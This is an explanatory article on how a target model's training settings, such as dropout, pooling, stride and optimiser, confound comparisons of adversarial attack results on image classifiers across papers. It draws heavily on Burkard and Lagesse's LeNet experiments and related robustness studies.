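# Hyperparameter choices as confounders when comparing adversarial attack results across papers

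## What an attack result measures

An adversarial attack is a procedure that makes small, deliberate changes to an input until a machine-learning model gets it wrong. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), traces the idea to 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to attack neural networks, and much of the work since has used image classifiers. A paper that introduces a new attack normally reports how little change the attack needed, or how often it worked, and compares that figure with those for older attacks.

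Suppose one paper reports that its attack fooled a classifier of handwritten digits with an average change of 1.4, and a second paper reports 1.8 for another attack. Each paper trained its own classifier, so the first attack may have needed a smaller change because its classifier was easier to fool, rather than because the attack was stronger.

Burkard and Lagesse (2019), in *Can Intelligent Hyperparameter Selection Improve Resistance to Adversarial Examples?*, complained that authors built their attacks on a single model without explaining why they chose it, which made their results hard to compare. The problem persisted, and Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) observed in *AttackBench* that each new attack beats its predecessors under a different experimental setup. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, re-ran seven attacks on networks that classify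 the nodes of a graph, in a study of more than 453,000 experiments. They concluded that how the attacked model is trained and which nodes are attacked can completely distort the results. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, make a similar complaint about success rates for attacks on generative AI systems.

### Measuring the size of a change

The target model is the trained model under attack. An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed slightly so that the target model misclassifies it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines x′ as an adversarial example for the original input x if the model misclassifies x′ and D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D is a measure of distance and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attack may make. The definition assumes that a change this small doesn't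 alter the true class, so a slightly altered 3 is still a 3. Papers disagree on whether the model must have classified x correctly originally.

Three measures of distance dominate work on images. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define them for pixel values that run from 0 (black) to 1 (white):

- L0 counts the pixels that changed.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance: square each pixel's change, add the squares and take the square root.
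- L-infinity is the largest change to any one pixel.

An image of four pixels is enough to show how far they can disagree.

| Image | Pixel values | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 | – | – | – |
| Two pixels changed | 0.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Four pixels changed | 0.4, 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

In the second row the changes are 0, 0.3, −0.4 and 0, so L2 is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. In the third row all four pixels change by 0.2, so L2 is √(4 × 0.04) = 0.4. The two-pixel change is smaller than the four-pixel change by L0, but larger by L2 and L-infinity. Two papers that use different measures can therefore rank the same pair of images in opposite orders.

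Distances depend on the units as well. On a scale of 0 to 255, the L2 distance in the second row would be 127.5. L2 also grows with the size of the image. A change of 0.05 to each of the 784 pixels in an image from MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, gives an L2 distance of 1.4. The same change to all 3,072 values of a small colour photograph from the CIFAR-10 set gives about 2.8. L0 counts the altered pixels but doesn't account for how many pixels the image has. Carlini and Wagner had to alter ten times as many pixels to fool a model on ImageNet, a set of large photographs, as on MNIST, but the ImageNet pictures have 114 times as many pixels. They warned that results between models are "not directly comparable".

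### Smallest distance and success at a fixed budget

Some attacks search for the smallest change that causes an error. Their authors report the mean or median of those changes over a set of test inputs, and this is the adversarial distance. Other attacks take the budget ε as given and try to cause an error within it. For these the usual figure is the attack success rate, or its complement, robust accuracy, which is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly. If d(x) stands for the smallest successful change an attack finds for input x, then

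success rate at ε = (number of inputs with d(x) ≤ ε) ÷ (number of inputs)

and robust accuracy is 1 minus that, provided that inputs the model already got wrong count as successes at distance zero.

The choice of budget can determine which attack looks better. For example, suppose two attacks are run on the same model and the same five images. Attack A needs changes of size 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2 and 2.0, and attack B needs 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. With a budget of 0.5, A succeeds on 20% of the images and B on none. With a budget of 1.0, A succeeds on 60% and B on all of them. With a budget of 2.0, both succeed on all of them. The mean distance is 1.0 for A and 0.8 for B. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes this sensitivity as a weakness of the success rate. A curve of success against budget is more informative than any single point on it. Conventional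 budgets help a little. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues), for example, fixes ε at 8/255 (about 0.03) for L-infinity and at 0.5 for L2 on its CIFAR-10 leaderboards.

When every attack reaches 100%, success rates can't show which is stronger. Carlini and Wagner compared their L2 attack with the older DeepFool, and both succeeded on every image. But their attack needed an average change of 1.36 on MNIST, against DeepFool's 2.11, and 0.17 on CIFAR-10, against 0.85, a fivefold difference. With no limit on the change, any working attack should reach 100%, if only by turning the image into a real example of another class. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise reporting distance for unbounded attacks. Burkard and Lagesse chose the Carlini-Wagner attack partly because it always succeeded on MNIST, which let them compare models by distance without having to account for failed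 attempts.

Mean distance can also mislead when it is reported without a success rate, because it leaves out failed attempts and can make a weak attack look strong. In one of Carlini and Wagner's tests on MNIST, the fast gradient sign method, a quick single-step attack, produced the intended wrong class in only 42% of attempts. Its mean L-infinity distance of 0.26 covers only those successes. The other 58%, which were probably the harder cases, have no distance to average.

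Both kinds of figure are also upper bounds. True robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every change within the budget, and Croce and colleagues explain that computing it exactly is generally intractable. When an attack fails on an input, a better attack might still have succeeded, so measured robust accuracy is at least as high as the true value. Likewise, the distance an attack finds is at least as large as the smallest distance at which an attack could succeed. A reader cannot tell from a large distance alone whether the target is hard or the attack is weak.

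### The attacker's goal and access

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong answer, such as making the model classify a 3 as a 7, which is usually harder. When Carlini and Wagner ran their L2 attack against a single ImageNet model, changing only the goal raised the mean distance about sevenfold. It was 0.32 for any wrong class, 0.96 for a class drawn at random and 2.22 for the class the model rated least likely.

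The choice of goal can also hide a difference between attacks. When any error by that ImageNet model counted as success, the fast gradient sign method, its iterative version and Carlini and Wagner's L-infinity attack all had a 100% success rate at a mean distance of 0.004. When the attack had to produce a randomly chosen target class, their success rates were 2%, 99% and 100%, respectively.

The attacker's access to the model matters just as much. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model completely and can compute its gradient, which shows how fast changing each pixel would raise the model's error. Most strong attacks follow the gradient step by step. In a query attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs, which may be confidence scores or just the predicted label. The number of queries is then a main measure of the attacker's effort. In 2019, Carlini and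 colleagues considered it unremarkable for a query attack to need more than 100,000 queries. By 2025, Vassilev and colleagues wrote that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000.

A transfer attack builds its adversarial examples on one model, the surrogate, and tries them on another, the target, so its measured strength depends on both trained models. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) compares attackers who may use only an undefended surrogate with attackers who may also choose a defended one. The attackers with the wider choice caused an expected loss of accuracy 3.73 times as large on CIFAR-10 and 2.15 times as large on ImageNet. Earlier evaluations used only undefended surrogates and therefore underestimated transfer attacks.

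### Choices inside the target model

The target in most of these experiments is a convolutional neural network, a type of model suited to grid-like data such as images. Whoever trains the network chooses its hyperparameters, or training settings, before or during training. Six of them come up repeatedly below.

A convolution kernel is a small grid of weights that slides across the image. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid called a feature map. A 5×5 kernel uses 25 pixels at each position, and a 3×3 kernel uses nine.

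The stride is the number of pixels the kernel moves at each step. On a 28×28 digit with no padding, a 5×5 kernel produces a 24×24 feature map with a stride of 1 and a 12×12 map with a stride of 2.

Max pooling shrinks a feature map by sliding a window over it and keeping only the largest value at each position. The window has no weights to learn. With the common 2×2 window and a stride of 2, the map shrinks to a quarter of its size, as *An Introduction to Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) notes. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016) describes average pooling, which keeps the mean of each window.

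Throughout training, dropout on the input layer repeatedly sets a new random selection of pixels to zero, so the network cannot rely too heavily on any single pixel. Dropout is normally off after training, so the attacker attacks the full network.

The activation function transforms each neuron's output before it passes to the next layer. Without a non-linear activation function, a stack of layers could represent only linear relationships. The most common one, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), turns negative values into zero and leaves positive values unchanged. The older sigmoid function maps every value into the range from 0 to 1 and flattens at both ends.

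The optimiser is the rule that adjusts the network's weights to reduce its error on the training data. Stochastic gradient descent takes small steps against the gradient, often with a momentum term that carries over part of the previous step. Other optimisers, such as Adam, adapt the step size for each weight and can produce a different final model from the same starting point.

These choices affect an attack's score even though they are not part of the attack. Burkard and Lagesse found this when they varied such settings one at a time on LeNet, a small digit classifier. Even with every setting fixed, training again from a different random start gives a slightly different model.

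### What a result depends on

All of this fits into one expression. A reported result R is a function of five things:

R = f(A, s, M, D, J)

- A is the attack, meaning the algorithm itself.
- s is the attack settings, such as the loss it optimises, its step size, number of steps, restarts and query limit, and the surrogate if it uses one.
- M is the target model, with its architecture, training settings, training data and random start.
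- D is the data: the particular inputs that the authors attacked.
- J is the scoring rule, which covers the distance measure, the budget, the attacker's goal and access, and what counts as a success.

A confounder is a factor that differs between two comparisons and affects the result, so that a reader mistakes its effect for that of the attack. The target model fits this description whenever each paper tests its own attack on its own model. In the example at the start, the first paper reported f(A₁, M₁) = 1.4 and the second f(A₂, M₂) = 1.8. (Settings, data and scoring rule drop out of the notation here on the assumption that they match.) The gap has two parts:

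f(A₁, M₁) − f(A₂, M₂) = [f(A₁, M₁) − f(A₂, M₁)] + [f(A₂, M₁) − f(A₂, M₂)]

The first bracket compares the attacks on one model, and the second compares the models under one attack. Both contain f(A₂, M₁), the second attack's result on the first paper's model, which neither paper measured. If it were 1.2, the gap of −0.4 would consist of +0.2 from the attacks and −0.6 from the models, so the second attack would be stronger even though it looked worse.

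Comparing two papers isolates the effect of the attack only if the other four terms match, or if someone has shown that the differences do not matter. The data term can differ even within a single paper. Carlini and Wagner used the first 1,000 test images for MNIST and CIFAR-10, whether or not the model classified them correctly, but only correctly classified images for ImageNet. Ngo and colleagues point out that the usual way of picking nodes in graph experiments may inflate success rates by leaving out well-connected nodes, which are harder to attack. When two algorithms have different hyperparameters, their settings cannot be matched one for one. A fair comparison has to match total queries rather than steps, because one attack may query the model twice per step and another may restart several times.

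In *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, Carlini (2018) mocked the mistake of comparing two defences that faced different attacks. He likened it to preferring a simple network with 99% accuracy on MNIST over a far more advanced one with 95% on CIFAR, a much harder set of images.

Changing the target model can change how attacks rank, because their scores may not all move by the same amount. One possible cause is gradient masking, where a model's gradients are a poor guide to adversarial examples, so an attack that follows them fails even though such examples exist nearby. Some defences mask gradients by design, but masking can also happen by accident, for instance when activation functions saturate and the gradient shrinks to almost nothing. A white-box attack that follows gradients may then fail on a model that a query attack, which needs no gradients, can still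 fool. Without masking, the white-box attack should do better than the query attack, so researchers treat the reverse result as one sign that the white-box attack has failed.

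## Estimating how far the target model's settings can move a result

One way to measure the effect of a training setting is to keep the attack and the images fixed, change only that setting in the target model, and measure how much the adversarial distance changes. Burkard and Lagesse did this at the University of Washington, and reported the same numbers in Burkard's master's thesis (June 2017) and a 2019 paper. They knew of no earlier work on how common hyperparameters affect a model's resistance to attack, and theirs appears to be the first study to vary the settings one at a time. A later master's thesis at the same university, *Adversarial Example Resistant Hyperparameters and Deep Learning Networks* (2021), extended the work to other architectures.

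*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (2017) reported an experiment on network design that covered thousands of randomly sampled networks, all trained on MNIST and attacked with the fast gradient sign method. For perturbation budgets (ε) below 0.2, every network's error rate grew roughly in proportion to the budget, following ε to a power between 0.9 and 1.1. The networks still aren't interchangeable as targets, because two networks can both follow this rule while one makes twice as many errors as the other at every budget.

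### How the experiment worked

Burkard and Lagesse's control model was a version of LeNet with two convolutional layers, each followed by 2×2 max pooling, and then a fully connected layer of 500 neurons. The convolutional layers had 5×5 kernels and a stride of 1. The model used ReLU and no dropout. They trained it on MNIST using stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum until it reached at least 98% accuracy. Every other model differed from the control in one setting and had to reach the same accuracy.

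They attacked each model with the targeted Carlini-Wagner L2 attack. For an image x and a target class t, this attack searches for the change δ that minimises

‖δ‖² + c · max(Z_other − Z_t, −κ)

Z_t is the score the network gives to the target class, and Z_other is the highest score it gives to any other class. The first term keeps the change small. The second is a penalty that shrinks as Z_t rises relative to Z_other, and the constant c sets the balance between the two terms. The attack's confidence setting, κ, controls how far Z_t has to exceed Z_other. Burkard and Lagesse set it to 0, so the attack searched for the nearest image that the model would only just assign to the target class.

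Running this attack on many images for every model would have taken too much computing time, so they chose one representative image per digit. For each digit, they attacked 100 images on the LeNet model, averaged the distances to each target class, and kept the image whose distances were closest to those averages. They then attacked each of the ten chosen images toward all nine wrong digits, for a total of 90 attacks per model, and compared the mean of the 90 distances.

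A small difference in that figure might come only from the random start. To measure this variation, they trained the control 100 times and attacked every copy. The mean distance averaged 2.28, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across the copies. They classed an effect of three to five of these standard deviations as low, five to seven as medium, and more than seven as high.

### The measured effects

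The table gives the mean distance for each variant. The last column is the variant's difference from the control, divided by 0.03. For example, the value for RMSprop is (1.98 − 2.28) ÷ 0.03 = −10. The values in this column are approximate because 0.03 is rounded.

| Setting changed | Value | Mean L2 distance | Standard deviations from control |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (average of 100 controls) | – | 2.28 | – |
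| Input dropout | 10% | 2.37 | +3 |
| | 20% | 2.43 | +5 |
| | 30% | 2.51 | +8 |
| | 40% | 2.57 | +10 |
| | 50% | 2.63 | +12 |
| Kernel size | 2×2 | 2.05 | −8 |
| | 3×3 | 2.17 | −4 |
| | 4×4 | 2.21 | −2 |
| | 5×5 (as control) | 2.23 | −2 |
| | 6×6 | 2.26 | −1 |
| Pooling size | 2×2 (as control) | 2.29 | 0 |
| | 3×3 | 2.18 | −3 |
| | 4×4 | 1.92 | −12 |
| | 5×5 | 1.89 | −13 |
| | 6×6 | 1.84 | −15 |
| Stride | 2 | 1.60 | −23 |
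| Optimiser (control: SGD) | AdaDelta | 2.27 | 0 |
| | Adamax | 2.19 | −3 |
| | Adam | 2.16 | −4 |
| | AdaGrad | 2.12 | −5 |
| | Nadam | 2.04 | −8 |
| | RMSprop | 1.98 | −10 |

A stride of 2 had the largest effect and cut the distance by 30%. Pooling over 6×6 windows cut it by 19%, RMSprop by 13% and 2×2 kernels by 10%. Input dropout was the only one of these settings that made the target clearly harder to attack than the control, with a 15% difference at the highest rate. Burkard and Lagesse linked this to dropout's usual role in reducing overfitting. The optimiser's effect surprised them, because an optimiser doesn't alter the features a network can extract.

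The activation function mattered less, except when it was linear. Sigmoid gave 2.26, ELU (a smoother relative of ReLU) 2.18 and tanh 2.14. A linear activation, which leaves each neuron's output unchanged, gave 1.91, about 12 standard deviations below the control.

Many settings made little or no difference. Burkard and Lagesse found no significant effect from momentum, the number of fully connected layers, how the initial weights were set, or penalties on large kernel weights. They rated the effect as low for batch size, the training loss, the number of filters, the number of neurons in the fully connected layer, dropout on that layer, and the initial bias values. They also tried penalising the neurons' outputs, but no model trained with a meaningful penalty of this kind reached 98%.

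The choice of digits produced larger differences than any of these settings. On the control models, the easiest of the 90 attacks needed an average change of 1.21 and the hardest needed 3.84. Burkard and Lagesse removed this source of variation by using the same ten images throughout, but separate papers seldom use the same images. Burkard and Lagesse measured a spread of 0.93 across pairs of image and target class. If a paper attacked 90 randomly chosen pairs, the standard error of its mean would therefore be about 0.1, three times the spread between training runs.

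### What these effects do to a comparison

In the table above, the same attack, run on the same ten images, has a mean distance of 2.63 on the model trained with 50% input dropout and 1.98 on the model trained with RMSprop. If two papers each reported one of these figures for their own attack, the attack with the lower figure would seem stronger, because it would appear to need about 25% less change. In the notation of the previous section, the bracket that compares the attacks is zero, and the whole gap of 0.65 comes from the target models.

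A gap like this can also make a weaker attack look stronger. If the second paper's attack needed 20% more change than the first's on any given model, it would still score about 2.38 on the RMSprop model, which looks better than 2.63. The two scores would be equal only if it needed 33% more change.

The lowest and highest values in the table, 1.60 for stride 2 and 2.63 for 50% dropout, differ by 39%. The Carlini-Wagner attack's lead over DeepFool on a single MNIST network was 36%, so changes to the target in this experiment moved the figure about as much as a major advance in attack design had.

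The paper that introduced the Carlini-Wagner attack reported a mean of 1.76 for randomly chosen target digits on its own MNIST network. On the control LeNet, the same attack averaged 2.28, or 30% more. Burkard and Lagesse adapted that paper's code but simplified the network, leaving out two of its four convolutional layers, one of its two fully connected layers and the 50% dropout between them. The two evaluations also used different images, so the network may not account for the whole gap.

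### How reliable the estimates are

Three of the variants repeat the control's settings under another name: the 5×5 kernel (2.23), 2×2 pooling (2.29), and ReLU (2.25). All three fall within two standard deviations of 2.28, as expected from the 100 control models.

Small differences between settings mean little. Two models with identical settings gave 2.23 and 2.29, a gap of 0.06, which is as large as the gap between the results for 3×3 and 5×5 kernels. When two single training runs are compared, the standard deviation of their difference is √2 × 0.03, or about 0.04, so a gap of three standard deviations is roughly 0.13. By that measure, RMSprop differs from Adam, but Adam, Adamax and AdaGrad can't be told apart.

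The "low" ratings are the least reliable. One of Burkard and Lagesse's two slightly different definitions of "low" uses the spread in results across the values they tried for a setting, usually five. If run-to-run variation follows a bell curve, the results of five models with identical settings will span more than three standard deviations about one time in five. Some settings rated low may therefore have no effect. The largest effects, at 10 to 23 standard deviations, are far too big to be explained by run-to-run variation.

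A more serious limitation is that they trained each variant only once. They measured the spread of 0.03 on the control settings and applied it to every other model, but a network trained with RMSprop or a stride of 2 might vary more from run to run. If the true spread for RMSprop were 0.1, its shortfall of 0.30 would be three standard deviations instead of ten.

Models that differ only in their random seed can vary greatly in certified robustness. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST with identical settings, stopping each when its test accuracy reached 99.4%. They then ran a verifier, which tries to prove that no adversarial example exists within a given budget, on 100 images per network. With an L-infinity budget of 0.007, the verifier succeeded on 54.3% of the images on average, with a standard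 deviation of 28.9 percentage points across the ten networks, even though their accuracies varied by only 0.057 points.

This is consistent with the figure of 0.03 because the two studies measured different things. When many images lie close to the threshold, the share of images at a fixed budget can change a lot while the mean distance barely changes. The verifier also had a limit of five minutes per image, so a failed proof doesn't show that an adversarial example exists. Even so, robust accuracy reported at a single budget may be less stable than Burkard and Lagesse's mean distance.

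Changing one setting can also change other things about the model. Burkard and Lagesse trained every model to the same minimum accuracy and noted that Adam and AdaGrad reached high accuracy faster than SGD. The optimiser results may therefore partly reflect shorter training. The paper doesn't report learning rates, the number of passes through the training data, or the final accuracy of each variant, so a reader can't separate their effects from the optimiser's.

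Stride has a similar problem. If the network pads its feature maps so that a stride of 1 preserves their size, the control passes 7 × 7 × 64 = 3,136 values to its fully connected layer. A stride of 2 in both convolutional layers would reduce this to 2 × 2 × 64 = 256 values, making the network much smaller as well. The paper doesn't specify the padding, which makes this variant hard to reproduce exactly.

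Anyone who cites the study should use the measured distances and ignore the one-line descriptions in its summary table, because three of those are wrong:

- For kernel size, the description is that smaller kernels increase adversarial distance. The measured distance falls from 2.26 with 6×6 kernels to 2.05 with 2×2.
- For stride, it is that a stride of 1 gives a lower distance. The control, with a stride of 1, has a distance of 2.28, against 1.60 for a stride of 2.
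- For input dropout, it is that high rates reduce the variation between digit pairs. The standard deviation across pairs is 0.93 on the control and 1.02 with 50% dropout.

The paper's main text gives the correct direction for kernel size and stride. The thesis and the paper contain the same errors.

### The combined model and the transfer test

Burkard and Lagesse then built a model from the settings that had seemed most protective: 40% dropout on the input, 10% dropout on the fully connected layer, 6×6 kernels, a stride of 1, 2×2 pooling, ReLU and random initial kernel weights. Its mean distance was 2.58. Input dropout of 40% alone had given 2.57, so the other choices added nothing measurable.

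The combined model is a weak test of whether effects add up. Its stride, pooling size and activation function were the same as the control's, and its 6×6 kernel had scored no higher than the control when tested alone. Dropout on the input was therefore almost the only setting that could have raised the distance. Burkard and Lagesse didn't combine the settings that lowered it, such as a stride of 2, large pooling windows and RMSprop. Two published models can easily differ in several such settings at once, and the study gives no estimate of the joint effect.

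They also compared the two models by the share of pixels that the attack changed noticeably, but the result depended on the cut-off for a noticeable change. The attack had to change a slightly larger share on the combined model when the cut-off was above 10%, but it changed a smaller share at cut-offs of 5% and 10%.

In their last test, a transfer attack, Burkard and Lagesse built adversarial examples on the original LeNet and tried them on the combined model. At confidence 0, as few as 2% succeeded. They took this to mean that the original model's close adversarial examples no longer existed on the combined model.

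That conclusion needs a comparison that neither the thesis nor the paper contains. An example built at confidence 0 lies right at the first model's boundary between two classes. A second model's boundary will be in a slightly different place, so the second model may well classify the example correctly even if that model is just as easy to attack directly. Burkard and Lagesse could have checked this by trying the same examples on another ordinary LeNet, since they had trained 100 of them.

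*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (Katzir and Elovici, 2021) reports an experiment close to the missing one. Katzir and Elovici trained 101 networks on MNIST that differed only in their random initial weights. They used one network to build 100,000 adversarial examples, all very close to its class boundaries, and tried them on the other 100. On average, 2% of the attempts produced the same wrong answer as on the first network, and 8% produced some wrong answer. The attack and network were different, so the result isn't an exact substitute for testing a second LeNet, but it shows that retraining alone, with the same settings, can produce a transfer rate of 2%.

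Results on colour photographs are more mixed. Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020), in *TREND*, ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on pairs of networks with the same design but different random starts. At confidence 0, between 1.4% and 6.9% of the examples transferred, depending on the network, the optimiser and the data set. For one design trained with SGD on CIFAR-10, raising the confidence to 30 increased the rate from 3.9% to 82.9%. But near-boundary examples don't always transfer badly. When Katzir and Elovici repeated their own experiment on CIFAR-10 with a larger network, 23% of attempts gave the same wrong answer and 36% gave some wrong answer.

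The direct measurement is better evidence that the combined model was harder to attack. The model's distance of 2.58 is ten standard deviations above the control, although it comes from only one training run.

### Other networks and a second attack

Burkard and Lagesse ran only one attack, against one small architecture on one data set. Their numbers show how far that attack's score can move when the target changes, but not whether a second attack's score would have moved by the same amount.

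Ravikumar and colleagues provide some evidence on both points, at least for the optimiser. They trained three network designs with SGD and with Adam, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The Carlini-Wagner attack at confidence 0 found smaller changes on the Adam-trained networks in all six comparisons. The reduction ranged from 2% to 35%, and four of the six were between 16% and 23%. Burkard and Lagesse had measured a 5% reduction for Adam on LeNet. Both studies found a reduction, but its size varies too much for either study's figure to be a safe estimate for a new network. Ravikumar and colleagues also mention weight decay, a penalty on large weights, only for the networks they trained with SGD, so the optimiser may not be the only difference.

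The second attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), gave the opposite result for one design. PGD follows the gradient in small steps while staying within a fixed budget, here 8/255 in L-infinity. On the VGG-11 network trained on CIFAR-10 with SGD, PGD fooled the model on about 83% of the images that the Carlini-Wagner attack could fool, compared with only about 40% on the Adam-trained version. The Adam-trained network was therefore much harder to fool with PGD, yet the Carlini-Wagner attack needed 23% less change to fool it than to fool the SGD-trained one. One possible reason is gradient masking that affected only PGD.

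A spread measured under one setting may not hold under another. In the same experiment, the number of images on which PGD fooled the network had a standard deviation of 80 for the VGG-11 networks trained with SGD and 593 for those trained with Adam.

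## Why architecture, dropout, pooling, kernel size and optimiser change the result

A training setting can change an attack's score only through the function the trained network computes. For small changes to an image, the adversarial distance depends largely on how far the correct class leads at the original image and how quickly changing the pixels can reduce that lead.

### Margin divided by gradient

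Let the margin m(x) be the network's score for the right class minus its score for a rival class. An attack towards the rival succeeds once the margin falls to zero. The gradient g of the margin lists how fast m rises as each pixel gets brighter. For a small change δ,

m(x + δ) ≈ m(x) + g · δ

Of all changes with the same L2 size, the one that points directly against g reduces the margin fastest, by ‖g‖ for each unit of distance. The distance to the boundary between the two classes is therefore roughly

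distance ≈ m(x) ÷ ‖g‖

A targeted attack has to cover this distance for its target class, while an untargeted attack only needs to reach the nearest rival.

For example, a linear classifier with two input pixels might have the margin m = 3x₁ − 4x₂. For the image (0.6, 0.2), the margin is 1.8 − 0.8 = 1 and the gradient (3, −4) has length 5, so the distance to the decision boundary is 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2. The best attack moves the image to (0.48, 0.36), where the margin is zero. Other training settings might have produced m = 2x₁ − x₂ instead. The margin for this image would still be 1, but the gradient's length would be only 2.24, so the attack would have to move the image 0.45, more than twice as far.

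With the L-infinity measure, an attacker can move every pixel by the full amount, so the sum of the gradient's absolute values replaces its length. The two distances become 1 ÷ 7 = 0.14 and 1 ÷ 3 = 0.33. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) proved the corresponding rule for the training loss under any such measure, and also found that the average gradient size closely tracked how vulnerable real networks were.

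The distance depends only on the ratio of the margin to the gradient. Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten makes both ten times as large and leaves every distance unchanged. A setting that cuts the margin by 5% and raises the gradient by 10% shortens the distance by 14%, even though the attack is the same.

The rule is exact for a linear model. In a neural network the gradient changes on the way to the boundary, so curvature matters too. Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, use a bound from earlier work that includes it. If the loss has to rise by c before the prediction changes, the smallest successful change is at least

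c ÷ ‖g‖ − 2σc² ÷ ‖g‖³

where g is now the gradient of the loss and σ is its largest curvature. With c = 1, ‖g‖ = 5 and σ = 2, the bound is 0.2 − 0.032 = 0.168. The boundary could thus be up to 16% nearer than the simple rule suggests.

### Input dropout

For a linear model trained with squared loss, the effect of input dropout has an exact formula. Suppose the model predicts Σwᵢxᵢ for a target y. Dropout removes each pixel independently with probability p and divides the remaining ones by 1 − p, which keeps the average input the same. The average prediction over all random masks is then the ordinary prediction, and each pixel adds a variance of wᵢ²xᵢ² · p/(1 − p). The average loss is

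(y − Σwᵢxᵢ)² + p/(1 − p) · Σwᵢ²xᵢ²

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second penalises large weights, and its strength rises from 0.11 at 10% dropout to 1 at 50%.

The penalty is smaller when a model spreads its weight over many pixels. Suppose that two pixels always equal 1 and the target is 1. The weights (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) both predict perfectly, but at 50% dropout the penalty is 1 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second. The gradient's length is 1 for the first pair and 0.71 for the second, so an L2 attack needs a 41% larger change to shift the second model's output by the same amount. An L-infinity attack needs the same size of change for both models, because the absolute weights sum to 1 in each. A paper that measures L2 distance could therefore find a benefit from dropout that a paper using L-infinity doesn't.

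Pixel scale also matters, because dropout's penalty depends on xᵢ². If black is 0, dropping a black pixel has no effect, and the weights on an always-black background go unpenalised. Burkard and Lagesse scaled their pixels to between −0.5 and 0.5, so dropping a black pixel turned it mid-grey. In a linear model, this would have penalised the background weights too.

The formula doesn't prove anything about LeNet, which is nonlinear and was trained with cross-entropy loss, but the measured distances did rise with each increase in input dropout, as the formula suggests. Burkard and Lagesse suggested that dropout helps by adding incomplete images to the training data. Their explanation is compatible with the formula, because the penalty comes from averaging the loss over those images.

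### Pooling and stride

Max pooling passes gradient only to the largest value in each window, while average pooling divides it equally among all the values. In a 2×2 window containing 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, an attacker can raise the output of max pooling by 0.2 by adding 0.2 to the largest value, which is an L2 change of 0.2. With average pooling, the smallest L2 change that has the same effect is 0.4, from adding 0.2 to all four values. The L-infinity change is 0.2 in both cases.

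A larger max-pooling window gives an attacker more places to create a false maximum. It also discards more information, since non-overlapping 6×6 windows keep only one value in 36. Either effect could explain why larger windows shortened the distance on LeNet, but Burkard and Lagesse didn't test the two separately.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness from Feature Maps of Convolutional Layers*, analysed the pooling layer that joins the convolutional layers to the classifier. They assumed that noise changes each entry of an H×W feature map independently, by an amount between a and b that averages zero. With average pooling, the probability that the output moves by γ or more is then at most

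2 · exp(−2HWγ² ÷ (b − a)²)

For changes between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.5, this bound is 27% on a 4×4 map and 0.07% on an 8×8 map. The bound for max pooling gets worse as the map grows. The proof covers random noise, which tends to cancel out in an average, but an attacker can push every entry in the same direction so that the changes don't cancel.

Their experiments are more relevant to attacks. They used adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples, and then attacked the trained networks with 20 steps of PGD. Reducing early strides from 2 to 1, which enlarges the later feature maps, raised robust accuracy from 36.57% to 41.97% for AlexNet and from 43.28% to 48.61% for VGG16. Accuracy on unaltered images rose too, from 70.56% to 77.34% for AlexNet. If the same share of correctly classified images had survived the attack as before, that rise alone would have lifted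 AlexNet's robust accuracy to 40.1%. Better accuracy on unaltered images therefore accounts for about two-thirds of AlexNet's gain in robust accuracy and about half of VGG16's.

Strides also cause aliasing, in which a fine pattern turns into a false coarse one. Suppose an attacker adds a ripple to a flat grey row, so that its values alternate between 0.6 and 0.4. A layer that keeps every second value outputs 0.6 throughout, as though the whole row had become brighter. Averaging neighbouring values first would remove the ripple. *FrequencyLowCut Pooling* (2022) points out that standard pooling and strided layers do nothing to prevent aliasing.

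Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba (2022), in *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks*, found that changing common layers to reduce aliasing was enough to make classifiers more robust. Grabinski and Keuper (2023), in *Fix your downsampling ASAP!*, also measured higher robustness with a pooling method designed to avoid aliasing, at similar accuracy on unaltered images. Aliasing is therefore probably one reason strides matter, though neither result shows how much of the stride effect in LeNet it explains.

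Another possible cause is shift invariance, which means that a network gives the same answer when an object moves within the image. Pooling encourages this. Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, proved that it can reduce robustness in a very simple case. One class is a single white dot on grey, and the other is a black dot in the same place. With grey as 0 and the dots as +1 and −1, a linear classifier can use that one pixel, and each image is at a distance of 1 from the boundary. A linear classifier that has to accept the dot anywhere can use only the image's total brightness. An attacker can then move the white-dot image to the boundary by darkening all d pixels by 1/d each, a total L2 change of 1/√d, or 0.036 for a 28×28 image.

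Singla and colleagues then varied the degree of shift invariance in networks trained on MNIST, and the more invariant ones were less robust. However, the effect depends on the data. On one artificial data set, the average distance was 0.113 for a fully connected network and 0.033 for a shift-invariant one. On another, built from regular waves, the shift-invariant network had the larger average distance, at 0.272 compared with 0.129 for the fully connected one.

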